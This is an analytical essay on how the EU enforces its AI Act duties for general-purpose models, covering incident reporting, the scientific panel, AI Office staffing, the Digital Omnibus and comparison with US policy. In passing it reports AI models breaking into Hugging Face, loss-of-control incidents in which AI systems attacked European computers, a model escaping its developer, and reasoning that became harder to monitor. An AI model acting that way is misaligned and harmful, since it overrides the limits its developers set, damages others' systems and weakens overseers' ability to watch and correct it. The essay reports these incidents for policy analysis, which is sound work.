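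Two facts about the Hugging Face case could matter more than the general argument. Stan describes one of the models as OpenAI's flagship. If OpenAI had already released that model in the EU, it could not easily rely on an exemption for work before release. The break-in happened before the Commission could impose fines, although the duties in Article 55 had applied for almost a year. OpenAI could object to a fine for conduct in July, so a fine would be easier to defend if the Commission found failures that continued after 2 August.

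The dispute also affects the Commission's power to test models. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But Article 92 does not mention unreleased models, and a company could argue that its model was not yet a general-purpose model in the legal sense.

The Code does not fill this gap, because its final version no longer requires a full risk assessment before a company uses a model internally.

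### Did OpenAI have to report the break-in?

Providers must report serious incidents, which the Act defines by their results, such as serious harm to property or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. A break-in at a software company might qualify if it exposed personal data or did enough damage.

The Code, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, is clearer than the Act because it also covers serious cybersecurity breaches and sets a five-day deadline for reporting them. But a company that has not signed could insist on the Act's definition, and even a signatory could argue that the research exemption removes the legal duty behind the Code's deadline.

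*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. For example, the AI Office might never hear about a model that escaped but did no damage before its developer stopped it. Herbosch sits on the scientific panel, but the article is not an official view.

OpenAI did inform the AI Office, so the dispute has had no practical effect so far. The public record does not show whether OpenAI considered this a legal duty or a courtesy. The difference matters because another company may be less willing to inform the Office if it believes it has a choice.

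### The scientific panel

The European Commission appointed 60 people to the scientific panel on 1 June 2026, according to its press release *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel's members chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who has long worked on catastrophic risks, as chair. The vice-chair is Nicolas Moës, who has served as executive director of The Future Society, the organisation that proposed tiers based on compute in September 2023.

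The European Commission's list of members includes three of the nine people who wrote the Safety and Security chapter: Yoshua Bengio, Markus Anderljung and Matthias Samwald. Several others come from the frontier-risk field, such as Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI. But most of the 60 work in universities, and they include specialists in law, ethics, robotics and disinformation. Frontier-risk experts hold both leading posts but do not clearly have a majority.

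The selection rules limited each country to three members and required at least 80% of members to come from the EU and its close partners, such as Norway and Switzerland. The panel is more open about possible conflicts of interest than the Code's drafting process was. The Commission publishes the panel members' declarations of interests, whereas it told applicants for the drafting posts only that it "might" publish theirs.

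Most of the panel's work is advice on how to test models and which ones belong in the systemic-risk tier. Its most unusual power is the "qualified alert", which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. The panel can send one to the AI Office if it has reason to suspect either of two things:

- a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level;
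- a model meets the conditions for the systemic-risk tier.

A simple majority must approve the alert, which means 31 votes if all 60 panel members take part. The alert must give the panel's reasons, the relevant facts and the provider's contact details. The Commission can then demand information, test the model, require changes, place the model in the systemic-risk tier or take no action. With the support of a third of its members, or 20 people, the panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider, but the Commission can refuse.

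No alert had become public by early December 2026. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that in July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on alerts to monitor models during the year before its own powers began. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until ten months of that year had passed, so nobody could have issued an alert for most of it.

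The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, model monitoring and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. It could have issued an alert about the summer's incidents, but alerts are more useful for dangers that officials have missed. This one would have added little, because the Commission already knew about the incidents and could question the companies on its own initiative.

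The following month, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether new models were becoming harder to monitor, which had been one of the subjects of that meeting. The panel may have influenced the question, since the meeting came first. However, Virkkunen opened the meeting, and the AI Office may have chosen the subject because it was already concerned.

### The AI Office's staff

In June 2026, the AI Office had more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, Virkkunen told a Polish MEP who had asked whether the EU could enforce the rules. Stan counted 36 people in the unit a few days before enforcement began. Either figure is less than half the 100 people that the Code's safety drafters had recommended a year earlier.

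Those 40 or so people have to read the largest developers' frameworks and Model Reports, process the replies to the August requests and possibly run their own tests. More models are also entering the systemic-risk tier because the compute threshold has stayed the same. The Commission was recruiting more staff in August, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, and it can call on outside experts for evaluations.

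The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes his research as covering the safety, verification and control of AI systems. Verification means proving mathematically that a system will behave as intended. This is a more traditional field than the study of catastrophic risk, though the two overlap. He was also on the Commission's list of panel members in November.

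The same announcement introduced a whistleblower tool, which the safety drafters had also wanted. Employees can use it to securely report possible violations of the Act.

The announcement also lists threats to fundamental rights among the systemic risks that providers must address, alongside the four that the Code makes compulsory. It does not specify how the AI Office would treat a company that considered discrimination as a risk and dismissed it, but a company that ignored the subject could not expect the Commission's support.

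### Calls for tougher enforcement

In November, The Future Society, Pour Demain and CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, published an open letter to the EU's heads of government. The MEPs Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk's summary, they called for the Commission to follow its questions with "the full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and the removal of models from the market.

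The letter's signatories argued that the newest models, especially Mythos, had acquired dangerous hacking abilities, and that AI systems had attacked European computer systems in loss-of-control incidents. They were more definite about the attacks than the Commission, which was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic that month where the EU had been affected.

The signatories' second demand was for the EU to be able to verify what companies declare about themselves, such as how much compute they used and what their tests found, because the strictest duties depend largely on these declarations. They also asked the EU to support an international "Technology Stability Board" that Canada had proposed.

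Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the AI Office judges companies largely by criteria the companies choose themselves, and that more access would not solve this problem. Some of these choices look technical but are not. When OpenAI tested what its GPT-6 Astra model could do, it counted a refusal as a success, assuming the model was able to do the task but unwilling. This is cautious because it is more likely to overstate a danger than to miss one. Another company could count refusals as failures and report a safer-looking result.

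OpenAI also acknowledged that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway. Martino Lena doubts that better science alone can settle whether the release was acceptable. She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points in a model's life at which such judgements arise, and that companies explain their decision at each one. Officials could then compare companies without imposing a single standard. Hungary has proposed a more intrusive remedy, placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories.

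Some of the weakness dates from the drafting of the Code. In July 2025, Brando Benifei, Axel Voss and other MEPs criticised its final rules on risk, and the AI Office now uses those rules to judge the companies that signed the Code.

### The case for moving slowly

The Commission responds that the law is strong enough because it forces companies to assess and reduce risks under threat of large fines or even bans, according to AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026). In Dublin, Virkkunen said the EU was ready to take "all necessary steps" to make companies comply. She has also argued that such incidents often cross borders and are likely to happen again, which is why the Commission is raising them in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

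The Commission has good reasons not to hurry. It has to collect evidence and hear the company before it can impose a fine, and a decision on the Hugging Face incident would depend on an untested reading of the research exemption. If the EU's Court of Justice rejected that reading, companies would know that their internal tests were exempt, and the AI Office would be worse off. The five-year limit gives the Commission time to build a stronger case.

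A quick fine could also discourage companies from being open. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the break-ins before they became public. If they were the first to be fined, other companies might consult their lawyers before reporting an incident. But the Commission could take their cooperation into account when setting a fine, and a regulator that never penalised companies for incidents they reported themselves would have little effect on safety.

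Delay does more harm in AI than in most industries because developers replace their models so quickly. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra by the time the Commission asked its November questions about the summer's incidents. A decision in 2028 might establish what the law means, but it would come too late to change how companies contained the models of 2026. Instead of imposing a fine or waiting, the Commission could use Article 92 to test a current model, which would give it its own evidence without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

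## Whether EU law protected the rules while US policy was reversed

In late 2023, frontier-risk experts were making progress in both Washington and Brussels. President Biden's executive order of 30 October required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and EU negotiators were close to agreeing on a tier for the most capable models. Three years later, the EU's duties apply and the Commission can enforce them, but President Trump has revoked the American order. One explanation is that EU legislators wrote the experts' gains into a regulation, while those in the United States depended on an executive order that the next president could revoke on his own.

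There is some truth in the claim that EU law protected the rules for general-purpose models while US policy was reversed. But the AI Act evidently did not protect all its rules equally well, since in 2026 EU legislators postponed and narrowed those for high-risk uses.

### What it takes to undo an order or a regulation

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the federal government. A new president can revoke it by signing another order, without a vote in Congress.

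Repealing Article 55 of the AI Act would take much longer than the US reversal did. The Commission would have to propose the change, and the Parliament and the Council would both have to agree. Until then, the duties would remain in force. Neither a Commission president nor the government of France or Germany could remove them alone.

The United States can protect rules in a similar way. If Congress had put the reporting duty into a statute, Trump would have needed Congress to repeal it. The legal difference is therefore that the EU put its rules in legislation, while the US put the reporting duty in an executive order. American states have provided a better test of this difference than the federal government has.

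### What the revocation ended

Biden's order gave the experts less than EU law later did, so they had less to lose when US policy was reversed. Under the order, a company training a model above the compute threshold had to tell the government about the training, how it protected the model's weights and what its adversarial tests had found, but it did not have to reduce the model's risks. By public estimates, no model on the market in late 2023 had been trained with that much compute, so the duty probably covered only future models. The order's thresholds were also meant to be temporary, as *Beyond FLOPs* notes.

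Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. In June 2025, his administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested advanced models, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but the testing continued. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that CAISI has voluntary agreements with major developers to evaluate models before release for national security risks, especially those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The firm says this process began under the Biden administration.

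A different federal compute threshold also survived. Since January 2025, a Treasury rule has restricted American investment in Chinese AI. It prohibits certain transactions involving systems trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, or 10^24 if the training data are mainly biological sequences. *Beyond FLOPs* treated the rule as current in 2026. The rule carried out another of Biden's executive orders, which Trump could easily have revoked, but it served a purpose that he shared.

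### State laws with the same threshold

California and New York have since put the order's figure of 10^26 FLOP into statutes:

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP and a compute cost above $100 million, or distillation from such a model |
| In effect from | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
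| Main duties for the most capable models | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | Safety and transparency; companies with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk | Safety and reporting |

California's law requires the largest developers to publish their frameworks, whereas the EU's Code of Practice requires them to publish summaries at most. New York's law also covers distilled models, which Google cited in 2023 when it objected to the EU's compute threshold.

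These laws were hard to pass. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as large ones. He signed SB 53 a year later. California must review its definition of a frontier model by January 2027, so even a threshold in a statute may change.

Trump cannot revoke a state law by executive order. In March 2026, his administration instead sent Congress a framework that called for overriding state AI laws, a step known as pre-emption. Pre-emption had not become law by June, according to a security executive quoted by CPO Magazine. The Justice Department also joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The Colorado law concerns biased decisions, so the case does not directly test the rules for frontier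 models.

The state laws are some of the best evidence for the legal explanation. The administration that ended Biden's reporting duty in a day had not removed California's much more detailed law eleven months after it took effect. But California's governor and legislature also wanted the law, so its survival does not depend on legal form alone.

### Washington's partial return to model testing

Federal policy has also moved back towards model testing. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed the order "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", which set up a classified process for measuring models' cyberattack abilities and deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The law firm Taft points out in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking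 Government Review of AI Models* that the order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or approval.

CAISI's existing agreements already covered tests before release. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) overlooks them when it calls the order the administration's "first direct engagement with pre-deployment evaluation". But the order did give the National Security Agency a role in testing and make the review of new models an explicit White House aim. Lewis Brisbois' *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* (2026) calls it a notable departure for an administration that had resisted anything it thought might slow innovation. The executive quoted by CPO Magazine attributes the faster return to testing to Anthropic's Mythos, the model whose hacking abilities had alarmed European officials that spring.

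The new US system is still much weaker than the EU's. The Next Web notes that a company can opt out if review would be commercially inconvenient. The system is also harder for outsiders to judge. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the administration finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it by September.

Congress may replace the voluntary system with a binding one. In June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft House bill that would pre-empt state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A Senate draft in September went further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that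 it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, again in exchange for overriding state laws.

The Senate draft might be a good exchange for frontier-risk experts, since a federal power to block models would be stronger than anything in the 2023 order. The House draft would be a bad one if it cancelled California's and New York's duties without adding comparable federal ones. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises. Trump can still veto a bill, so a strict federal law is not certain.

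The United States ended its federal reporting duty, but voluntary testing continued, two large states passed binding laws and the administration partly changed its mind, so "collapse" is too strong a word. American developers still have no general federal duty to assess and reduce the kinds of risk that Article 55 covers.

### How the Digital Omnibus became law

The EU's regulation faced its first serious revision when the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. EU leaders had asked for simpler rules after two former Italian prime ministers, Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi, reported on the single market and Europe's competitiveness. According to the Council of the European Union's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a leaked note to the governments' ambassadors, the governments agreed their position on 13 March 2026, the Parliament confirmed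 its own on 25 March, and the first trilogue took place the following day.

By 17 April, negotiators had settled most of the text. Five disputes remained for a second trilogue on 28 April:

- how to word new bans on AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material;
- whether to remove products such as medical devices, toys and machinery from the Act's direct high-risk requirements;
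- whether the AI Office should be the only supervisor of systems that companies build on their own models;
- how long existing generative AI systems should have before they must mark their output as artificial;
- when each country must open a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised environment for testing new AI.

None of these disputes concerned the duties of model providers under Articles 53 and 55. The second dispute shows how the need for agreement between institutions can protect a rule. The Parliament wanted to move all the listed product laws into a category where most of the Act does not apply directly. The Council note reports "no support" among governments for such a radical change. The final law moved only machinery, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery law by August 2028.

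The Parliament approved the Omnibus on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before many of the high-risk rules would have started to apply. The process took eight months, which is slow compared with an executive order but fast for an EU law. Legislators can therefore change the Act quickly when the three institutions want roughly the same thing.

### What the Omnibus changed for general-purpose AI

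The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final text of the Omnibus, did not amend Articles 51 to 55, which define the systemic-risk tier and set out providers' duties. It also left alone Articles 88 to 94 and Article 101, which contain most of the Commission's powers over models, including fines. The main changes that affect general-purpose AI are elsewhere:

- *Codes of practice:* the Commission no longer approves codes through implementing acts.
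- *Resources:* the AI Office must receive "adequate resources" for enforcement, subject to the normal EU budget procedure.
- *Supervision of products:* the AI Office becomes the only supervisor of most AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. ChatGPT is an example.
- *Tests for bias:* model developers may process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias. They have no duty to do so.
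- *Sexual imagery:* from 2 December 2026, the Act bans systems designed to generate sexual images of real people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. It also bans systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards.

The first change has little practical effect on the Code of Practice, because providers can still rely on a code that the Commission considers adequate. The third gives the AI Office considerably more power. When it investigates a company's AI *system*, it can now inspect the company's EU offices, seal its records and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The Act's articles on *models* do not mention a power to enter offices. But the same few companies make both, so an investigation of a chatbot could also bring officials into contact with the people who developed its model.

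The ban on sexual imagery gave child protection groups something they had failed to get from the Code's drafters. The Code only requires companies to consider abusive imagery, among other subjects, when they look for other systemic risks. In the Omnibus, legislators banned the worst systems outright, so it was not simply deregulation.

### Why the high-risk rules fared worse

The main high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, the day the Commission also gained its power to fine providers of general-purpose models. Both dates were in Article 113 of the same regulation. The Omnibus changed one and kept the other:

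| | High-risk uses | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Due on 2 August 2026 | Most duties for listed uses, such as recruitment | The Commission's enforcement powers |
| Duties already in force when the Commission proposed the Omnibus | No | Yes, for three months |
| Practical guide to compliance | Technical standards, mostly unfinished | Code of Practice, finished in July 2025 |
| Main enforcer | National authorities, some of them not yet ready | AI Office |
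| Companies affected | Many, including European manufacturers and small firms | Few in the systemic-risk tier, mostly American |
| Result | Postponed to December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products | Unchanged |

Comparing the general-purpose AI rules with the high-risk rules is more useful than comparing the EU with the United States, because both sets of rules are in the same regulation. If being in a regulation were enough to protect a rule, the high-risk rules would have started on time too.

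Legislators justified the delay in the Omnibus by saying that technical standards and national authorities were both late. The evidence on standards is convincing. In *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, the European Parliament's research service reports that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026.

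Neither problem affected general-purpose models in the same way. The Commission has not requested standards for them and directs companies to the Code instead. The AI Office enforces the rules for the whole EU, so companies do not have to wait for 27 governments to appoint authorities. Frontier-risk experts helped write the Code. They and the other drafters finished it before the duties began, which removed a strong practical argument for delay.

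Late standards can explain why the Omnibus changed the dates for the high-risk rules, but not why legislators also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which helps determine whether AI in a product counts as high-risk. The Council note had described a narrower definition as a way to "clearly reduce the number" of high-risk systems. The special treatment of machinery also suggests that legislators wanted to weaken the high-risk rules as well as delay them. European manufacturers had more to gain from this than from weaker rules for models they do not develop, and their governments and MEPs had good reason to listen to them.

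Raposo (2026), a legal scholar, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that Brussels only bought itself time. This understates the importance of the narrower definition and the treatment of machinery, but most of the high-risk duties are still in the Act, which protected them better from repeal than from delay.

Timing probably also helped protect the rules for models. Developers' duties had already begun when the Commission proposed the Omnibus, and most of the leading Western developers had signed at least part of the Code. Companies that had spent money on complying had less to gain from a delay than a year earlier. Legislators could still have postponed the Commission's power to impose fines, but this would have left binding duties with no effective penalty.

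The incidents of summer 2026 do not explain why the Omnibus spared the rules for models, because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, after the Parliament and the Council had voted. News of Mythos came in the spring and might have discouraged last-minute amendments, but the Commission had already left the model duties out of the changes it proposed in November 2025. The break-ins are more likely to protect the rules in future, because a politician who wants to weaken them now has to explain why companies should have less responsibility for containing their models.

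### What the Commission can change alone

The regulation protects some parts of the rules for models much better than others:

| | Fixed in the Act | Left largely to the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | A compute threshold and criteria for adding models below it | The level of the threshold and decisions to add models |
| Duties | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | Whether a code of practice is an adequate way to comply |
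| Enforcement | Powers and maximum fines | Whether to investigate, test a model or impose a fine |
| Capacity | A general requirement for adequate resources | The number and expertise of staff, within the EU budget |

If a future Commission president wanted to weaken these rules as quickly as Trump ended the American reporting duty, the Commission could immediately stop sending requests for information and could move staff out of the AI Office's safety unit. It could also raise the compute threshold through a delegated act, which would release some companies from Article 55 without amending that article.

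The Parliament or the Council could block the delegated act, but only by voting to object. The Parliament would need a majority of all its members, at least 361 of 720, and the Council would need a qualified majority. Either could also revoke, at any time, the Commission's power to change the threshold. The threshold is therefore much better protected than an executive order, but much less protected than Article 55 itself, because a change would take effect if neither institution reached the majority needed to block it.

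The Code of Practice is even less secure, although it contains many of the details that frontier-risk experts cared about most, such as tests by independent evaluators and the four risks that companies must assess. The AI Office can invite companies and experts to revise it, and the Commission can decide that a weaker version is adequate. Neither step requires a vote in the Parliament. The drafters already softened several duties in 2025 without any change to the Act.

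The Commission also largely decides whether to enforce the rules. For AI systems under the AI Office's supervision, the Omnibus lets a national authority request action, and the Office must say within four months what it intends to do or why it will not act. Legislators did not add a similar deadline for models, so a government could complain that the Commission was ignoring a dangerous model, but the Commission would not have to answer by a particular date.

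Even an unenforced duty has some value, however, because companies are still legally bound by it and the Commission can fine them years after a violation. A company that ignored Article 55 under a lenient Commission could therefore be penalized by the next one. A company that stopped reporting after Trump revoked Biden's order did not face that risk.

### How much legal form explains

The best argument for the legal explanation is that the EU rules survived the 2025 campaign, in which the Trump administration took part. The Commission could answer calls for a delay by pointing out that only the Parliament and the Council could change the dates. A body that had issued the rules on its own could not have given that answer. US state laws also support this explanation, since Trump has needed help from Congress or the courts to remove them.

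The main argument against the view that EU law protected the rules for models is that nobody with enough power has yet made a serious attempt to repeal them. The United States elected a president who opposed his predecessor's policy. The EU also held elections in 2024, but Ursula von der Leyen remained Commission president, and her Commission did not ask to weaken Article 55 when it proposed the Omnibus. Legal protection matters most when the people in power want to remove a rule. When they did want to weaken the rules for high-risk uses, the regulation slowed them by only eight months.

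Legal form and political support are also hard to separate. The AI Act had overwhelming support in the Parliament and among member state governments, while Biden used an executive order partly because Congress had passed no comparable law. The EU rules might therefore have lasted because of the broad support that got them passed, rather than because they were in a regulation. If so, a campaign that persuaded Congress to pass a narrow and unpopular statute might not have protected its gains for long.

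Making the law a regulation probably protected the basic duties from sudden reversal. The duties probably avoided a negotiated delay because the Code was finished, few companies were affected and there was no strong European opposition. The experts contributed more clearly to the Code than to the choice of a regulation, which the Commission made in 2021, before the bill covered general-purpose models.

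Records from the drafting of the Omnibus would help to show whether legal form protected the rules. If Commission officials considered postponing the fines for model providers but concluded that the Parliament or the Council would refuse, the need for their consent helped protect the rules. If nobody suggested a postponement, legal form probably mattered less than the fact that nobody had a reason to change the rules. The Council's written comments from early 2026 could show whether any government asked for a delay and, if so, why the others rejected it.

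Future decisions will be harder tests of whether law protects the rules. In the United States, Congress could override California's and New York's laws without replacing their duties, which would show how little protection a state statute offers against a hostile federal majority. In the EU, a proposal to weaken Article 55, backed by the Commission and several large governments, would be a better test than another general simplification package. If it failed because the Parliament refused its consent, the case that EU law protects the rules would be much stronger than it is now.
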